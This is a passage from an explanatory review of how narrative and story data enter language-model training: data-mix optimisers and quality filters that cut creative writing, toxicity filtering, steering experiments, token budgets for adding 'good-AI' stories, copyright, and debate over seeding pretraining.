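In the example, the argument includes an explicit judgment about what the pharmacist should do, while the story leaves the reader to infer it. If the argument worked better, the reason could be that judgment rather than the form. The experiment would therefore need stories and reports both with and without a stated judgment. It would also need stories with no ethical content, like those based on the handbook, to show what training on stories does by itself.

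A test of story form could keep the events fixed and vary the type of document, adapting the matching method from *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models. That study used documents in groups of four. Documents in each group had the same type, length and set of names, and differed only in the purpose they attributed to the users. The study assigned names in advance because, in a pilot, the model that wrote the documents had put the same invented person in more than half of them.

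Comparing a story with a report of equal length is also difficult, because a story usually needs more words to cover the same events. Cutting the story could remove what makes it effective, and padding the report could weaken the report. One solution is to run the comparison twice, once with texts of equal length and once with texts of natural length that cover the same number of events. If stories did better only in the second comparison, their extra words could be the reason.

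The researchers would also need several independently written versions of each training set, because one batch of stories might share a quirk unrelated to the story form. The tests should cover the model's opinions, advice and tool use, both before and after post-training. A multiple-choice test alone would not show whether training on arguments makes a model better at stating a principle while training on stories makes it better at acting on one.

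Labelling half of each set as fiction and half as fact would also test whether models give less weight to invented events. If the label changed whether a model said the pharmacist existed but not how it behaved, the model would have learned the story's lesson without treating the story as fact.

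## How should developers choose narrative data?

Few developers decide what share of a model's training text should be stories. That share is usually a by-product of software that selects text to raise scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. A developer who cares about stories should start by measuring their share and, if necessary, setting a minimum. There is better evidence for improving a model's conduct by adding a modest amount of purpose-written text late in training than by removing villains and dark themes, though nobody knows how much to add.

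### From web crawl to training mix

Developers start with a web crawl that is too large and messy to use whole. After removing spam and duplicates, they usually run a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page, and keep the pages with the highest scores. They then choose how much of the training mix should come from each kind of text. Both the classifier and the choice of mix can change the share of stories in the training data.

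For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used educational filter, a large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to imitate the ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score. A short story that explains how tides work could therefore score lower than an encyclopedia article with the same facts because of its style alone.

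Other classifiers may favour fiction. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's classifier on examples of good text that included WildChat, the chatbot log in which Hamilton and Mimno found so much fan fiction. The team's published figures don't show whether the share of stories rose.

### Tuning the web to two tests

Wettig and colleagues give the clearest example of how the choice of a mix affects stories. They defined 24 topics, such as "Health" and "Religion", and 24 formats, such as "Tutorial" and "Creative Writing". A large model labelled sample pages, and two small classifiers learned from those labels and sorted the whole corpus. The researchers then chose a share for each category in four steps:

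1. They drew 512 random mixtures of the categories and trained a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each.
2. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on two tests. MMLU covers school and university subjects, and HellaSwag asks what is likely to happen next in a scene.
3. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a test result from a mixture.
4. They searched for the mixture with the best predicted result, without letting any category exceed 6.5 times its natural share.

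They did this once for topics and once for formats. The table compares some of the resulting shares, in percent, with the shares that two quality filters produce on their own. The DCLM filter favours text resembling conversations with GPT-4.

| Category | Corpus | Tuned to MMLU | Tuned to HellaSwag | Tuned to both | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
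| Transcripts of speech (format) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Tutorials (format) | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

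Tuning to both tests removed more than four fifths of the creative writing and nearly all the transcripts, which include interviews and film dialogue. Personal blogs lost much less, so a lot of true narrative probably remained. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the share of the "Literature" topic, which is mostly criticism and other humanities, but lowered the share of creative writing. A developer who checked only topics would have missed this loss.

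Choosing data based on HellaSwag led to far more tutorials and less creative writing, even though the benchmark tests predicting what happens next. This is probably because many of its questions come from how-to articles.

Wettig and colleagues also combined their mix with each quality filter. The mix fixed the size of every category, and the filter only chose pages within each category. On its own, the DCLM filter almost tripled the share of creative writing, but in the combined version that share would be back near 0.3 percent.

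The tuning worked by the usual standard of average test scores. A model with about a billion parameters averaged 54.6 percent on nine tests, up from 51.6. Eight scores rose, while the score on Social IQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions, fell. That score fell by only 0.6 points, and it rose when the researchers added the same mix to FineWeb-Edu, so the drop is at most a hint that the missing stories mattered.

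### Why an optimiser removes stories

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the mixture optimiser behind Olmo 3. It predicts the loss on each test i with the formula

loss = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … ),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of text, and the numbers cᵢ and A come from experiments with small models. A negative A means that more of that text improves the score.

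Suppose that, for some test, A is −2 for science pages and 0 for stories. Moving five percentage points of the mix from stories to science multiplies the exponential part by e^(−0.1), which cuts it by about 10 percent. The predicted drop in loss doesn't depend on what else the stories were teaching the model. The optimiser can therefore remove stories that do no harm, simply because other data helps more on the chosen tests.

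Chen and colleagues used 52 tests, about half of them in mathematics or programming. Seventeen are versions of one set of programming exercises in different languages. One, LAMBADA, is built on passages from novels. None requires the model to write a story. Ettinger and colleagues developed a measure of how well a base model predicts real chatbot conversations, which would include some fiction, but it isn't among the 52.

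Another problem is that Chen and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 30 million parameters. If stories help with a skill that appears only in much larger models, as reasoning about false beliefs did in Rivière and colleagues' tests, these experiments would probably miss that benefit.

In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the share of web pages about literature fell from 5.8 percent to 4.8 percent with a full calculation, and to 2.7 percent with a cheaper shortcut. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, rose from 0.5 to 13.6 percent both times. That was the maximum allowed, equal to four passes through the collection in a run of a trillion tokens. (In the final Olmo 3 mix, its share was 2.6 percent.)

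The shortcut achieved 98 percent of the full calculation's improvement in test results with little more than half as much literature. Mixes with very different amounts of humanities text can therefore score almost equally well, so developers have more freedom than the optimiser's precise percentages suggest.

Developers have a practical reason to use narrative data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified 573,000 English chatbot conversations and found that 34 percent asked for fiction, defined broadly as anything imaginative or not grounded in fact. The share of fiction in training data needn't match its share of use, since a model may learn to write stories even if they make up a small part of its data. But fiction is a large enough share of requests that the tests used to choose the training mix should include it.

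A developer could add tests of plot, motive and dialogue, or require that creative writing make up at least, say, 2 percent of the mix. The optimiser already accepts upper limits, and a lower limit is the same kind of constraint. Running the optimiser with and without the minimum would give an estimate of how much the stories lower test scores.

### What toxicity filters do to novels

Many developers also filter out toxic text. Longpre and colleagues tested a common tool, Google's Perspective API, which is trained on online comments to detect profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. A well-edited novel can contain a murder threat, and by such measures books were the most toxic source in the Pile, even though they scored well on a quality classifier.

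*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) objects on literary grounds to one definition of toxic language used on BookCorpus. The definition covers flirtation and anything sexual, threatening or insulting, and the paper argues that a novel without those things "would be rather dull".

Longpre and colleagues also tested how filtering web text by toxicity affects models trained on it. Removing the most toxic 39 percent of the text lowered scores on question-answering tests by 2.7 percent on average, and by 1.4 percent on questions drawn from books. Removing the least toxic 8 percent instead raised scores on the book questions by 3.8 percent. The first filter may have lowered scores partly because it left less text to train on.

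The quality filter lowered scores on book questions more than the toxicity filter did. Keeping only the best-rated 46 percent of pages raised the average score by 0.7 percent but lowered scores on book questions by 6.7 percent. This is odd because the classifier was trained partly on books as examples of good text. Evidently, training only on web pages that resemble a reference collection can lower scores even on questions about that kind of text.

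### Can bad examples make a model easier to correct?

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge training data by the finished model rather than the base model. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts.

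| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a direction that represents toxicity. Li and colleagues think it works better after training on 4chan because of how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions. If toxic text is rare, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it damages them too. They measure this overlap, or entanglement, as

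Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, and j runs over all the other concepts. In a toy network with only four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare pattern dropped sharply as its share of the data grew. In the larger models, the researchers didn't measure entanglement directly, but they found that toxicity was easier to detect in the internal activity after training on 4chan.

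With steering, the benefit peaked at around 10 percent. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the 2.6 figure exaggerates its advantage. With weak steering, both models predicted ordinary text about equally well, and the 4chan model was still less than half as toxic. But adding 4chan text improved the results of training on example answers, a standard part of post-training, by less than two points.

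These were small models, and abusive posts differ from stories about villains. An insult is also easier to recognise than a deceptive plan. Still, Tice and colleagues found something similar. After post-training, the model that had trained on documents about bad AI throughout behaved better than the unfiltered one. Both results are reasons not to assume that a model without villains in its training data will be easier to train to behave well.

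### Remove or add, early or late?

Adding documents in which AI behaves well helped Tice and colleagues' models much more than filtering out text about AI. No experiment has removed only fictional villains, and the toxicity results suggest that doing so could make a model worse at recognising bad behaviour.

Adding narrative data late in training is the sensible place to start. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents added only at the end of training worked almost as well after post-training as documents included throughout. Ettinger and colleagues also prefer to save small, valuable sources for midtraining because they would have little effect among trillions of tokens. A short stage is also easier to repeat than all of pretraining if a batch of stories teaches the wrong lesson.

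But bad examples also had their worst effects late, so mistakes at that stage could do more damage. Later post-training also has to agree with the stories. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, changing 2 percent of the later examples undid most of what the documents had taught.

### How many tokens would it take?

The table lists the amounts of data used in the main experiments and the share each would make up of a 15-trillion-token corpus, which is about two and a half times the size of Olmo 3's.

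| Added text | Tokens | Effect on conduct | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first stories | 14 million | Improved | 0.0001% |
| Anthropic's later stories, added to other documents | 30 million | Improved | 0.0002% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' "quarantine" documents | 300 million | Improved, but not reliably at other model sizes | 0.002% |
| Good-AI documents, OpenAI | 340 million | No consistent effect on realistic tests | 0.002% |
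| Hyperstition creature stories | 346 million | Weak | 0.002% |
| Good-AI documents late in training, Tice and colleagues | 500 million | Large, on multiple-choice questions | 0.003% |
| Hyperstition novels | 881 million | Weak | 0.006% |
| Good-AI documents throughout, Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion | Large, on multiple-choice questions | 0.04% |

The effect doesn't grow steadily with the amount of text. Anthropic's stories, the smallest additions, improved conduct in scenarios where the model could act, while the Hyperstition novels had little effect despite containing about 30 times as much text. The table can't show how much text is enough because the models and tests differed too much, but it suggests that content matters more than length.

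Advocates of seeding pretraining often aim for 1 percent because Tice and colleagues used that share. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1 percent is 150 billion, about 27 times what Tice and colleagues added. Reaching that total would take 60 million stories of the length Anthropic used, or nearly 900,000 Hyperstition novels.

Developers would need fewer stories if they repeated each one during training. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models can train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss, so 15 million different stories would be enough. Generating them would cost under $40,000, at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens. Checking them would be much harder. If they resembled the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, about 13 million of them would contain "Elias", "lighthouse" or another of the eleven overused words.

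But the effect may depend on the number of examples rather than their share of the training data. If so, 5.5 billion tokens would be enough for a corpus of any size. One percent of a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's is only a billion tokens, or 400,000 stories, so a developer could test several amounts at that stage before paying for anything larger.

### Which characters, and how to test them?

Because of the affinity effect, developers should write mainly about characters who resemble the Assistant, such as knowledgeable and polite advisers, and check those characters more carefully than they check the villains.

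Stories should also include situations in which good conduct is difficult. A helper who only meets grateful people gives the model no example of staying helpful after an insult. When a character refuses to do something, the story should make the reason clear, because Anthropic got much better results when examples included the AI's reasoning about its values.

A trial of new stories could use matched reports and stories without ethical content as comparisons, as in the pharmacist experiment. The developer should train each version more than once, give every copy the same post-training, including reinforcement learning, and then test it in situations that the stories never mention. Ordinary benchmarks would show whether the added stories made the model worse at other tasks. Readers should also compare the models' fiction without knowing which model wrote it, because the stories could make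 a model kinder but its writing duller.

### Copyright

Developers who want to train on published novels also have to consider copyright. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, another judge ruled for the developer because the plaintiffs had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, but he suggested that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. Neither ruling binds other courts. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights-holder has opted out. Licensed novels and books in the public domain carry the least legal risk.

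### Where people disagree

Supporters of seeding training data with stories about good AI argue that habits from pretraining can survive later training, and that the stories are cheap to produce and require no new technique. They don't expect the stories to solve alignment, but think even a small reduction in the risk from powerful AI would be worth the cost. Tice and colleagues' results are their best evidence.

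Sceptics reply that choosing the right answer to a question about AI is very different from behaving well as an agent, and OpenAI's experiment supports this view. Anthropic and Google DeepMind got better results, but these support seeding more as a supplement to post-training than as protection in case post-training fails.

Another worry is that the training could make a model less capable and bring no benefit. Tice and colleagues' models did slightly worse on standard benchmarks after training on documents about AIs behaving well. This is a serious objection to devoting 1 percent of pretraining to such documents before anyone has shown that they benefit agents. It is a much weaker objection to including 30 million tokens of stories, which would replace very little other text.

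Writers also worry that models will avoid or soften dark material. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* points out that models learn to refuse many subjects that matter in fiction, and that people use stories to work through painful experiences. A novelist who needs a frightening stalker, for example, can't use a gentle one. This objection applies mainly to filtering, since developers can add good characters without removing bad ones. But a large enough supply of gentle stories might also make a model's villains less convincing.

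The hardest disagreement is over who should choose the values. Anthropic's stories follow a constitution that the company wrote, and people who disagree with it have no say in it. Leaving the data alone also favours some values over others. A corpus of old novels includes its period's views on empire and marriage, and a quality filter favours text that resembles the examples its designers chose. Developers could at least publish their stories, the principles behind them and the share of fiction in the final training mix. Outsiders could then see which characters' views prevail in the stories and raise objections.
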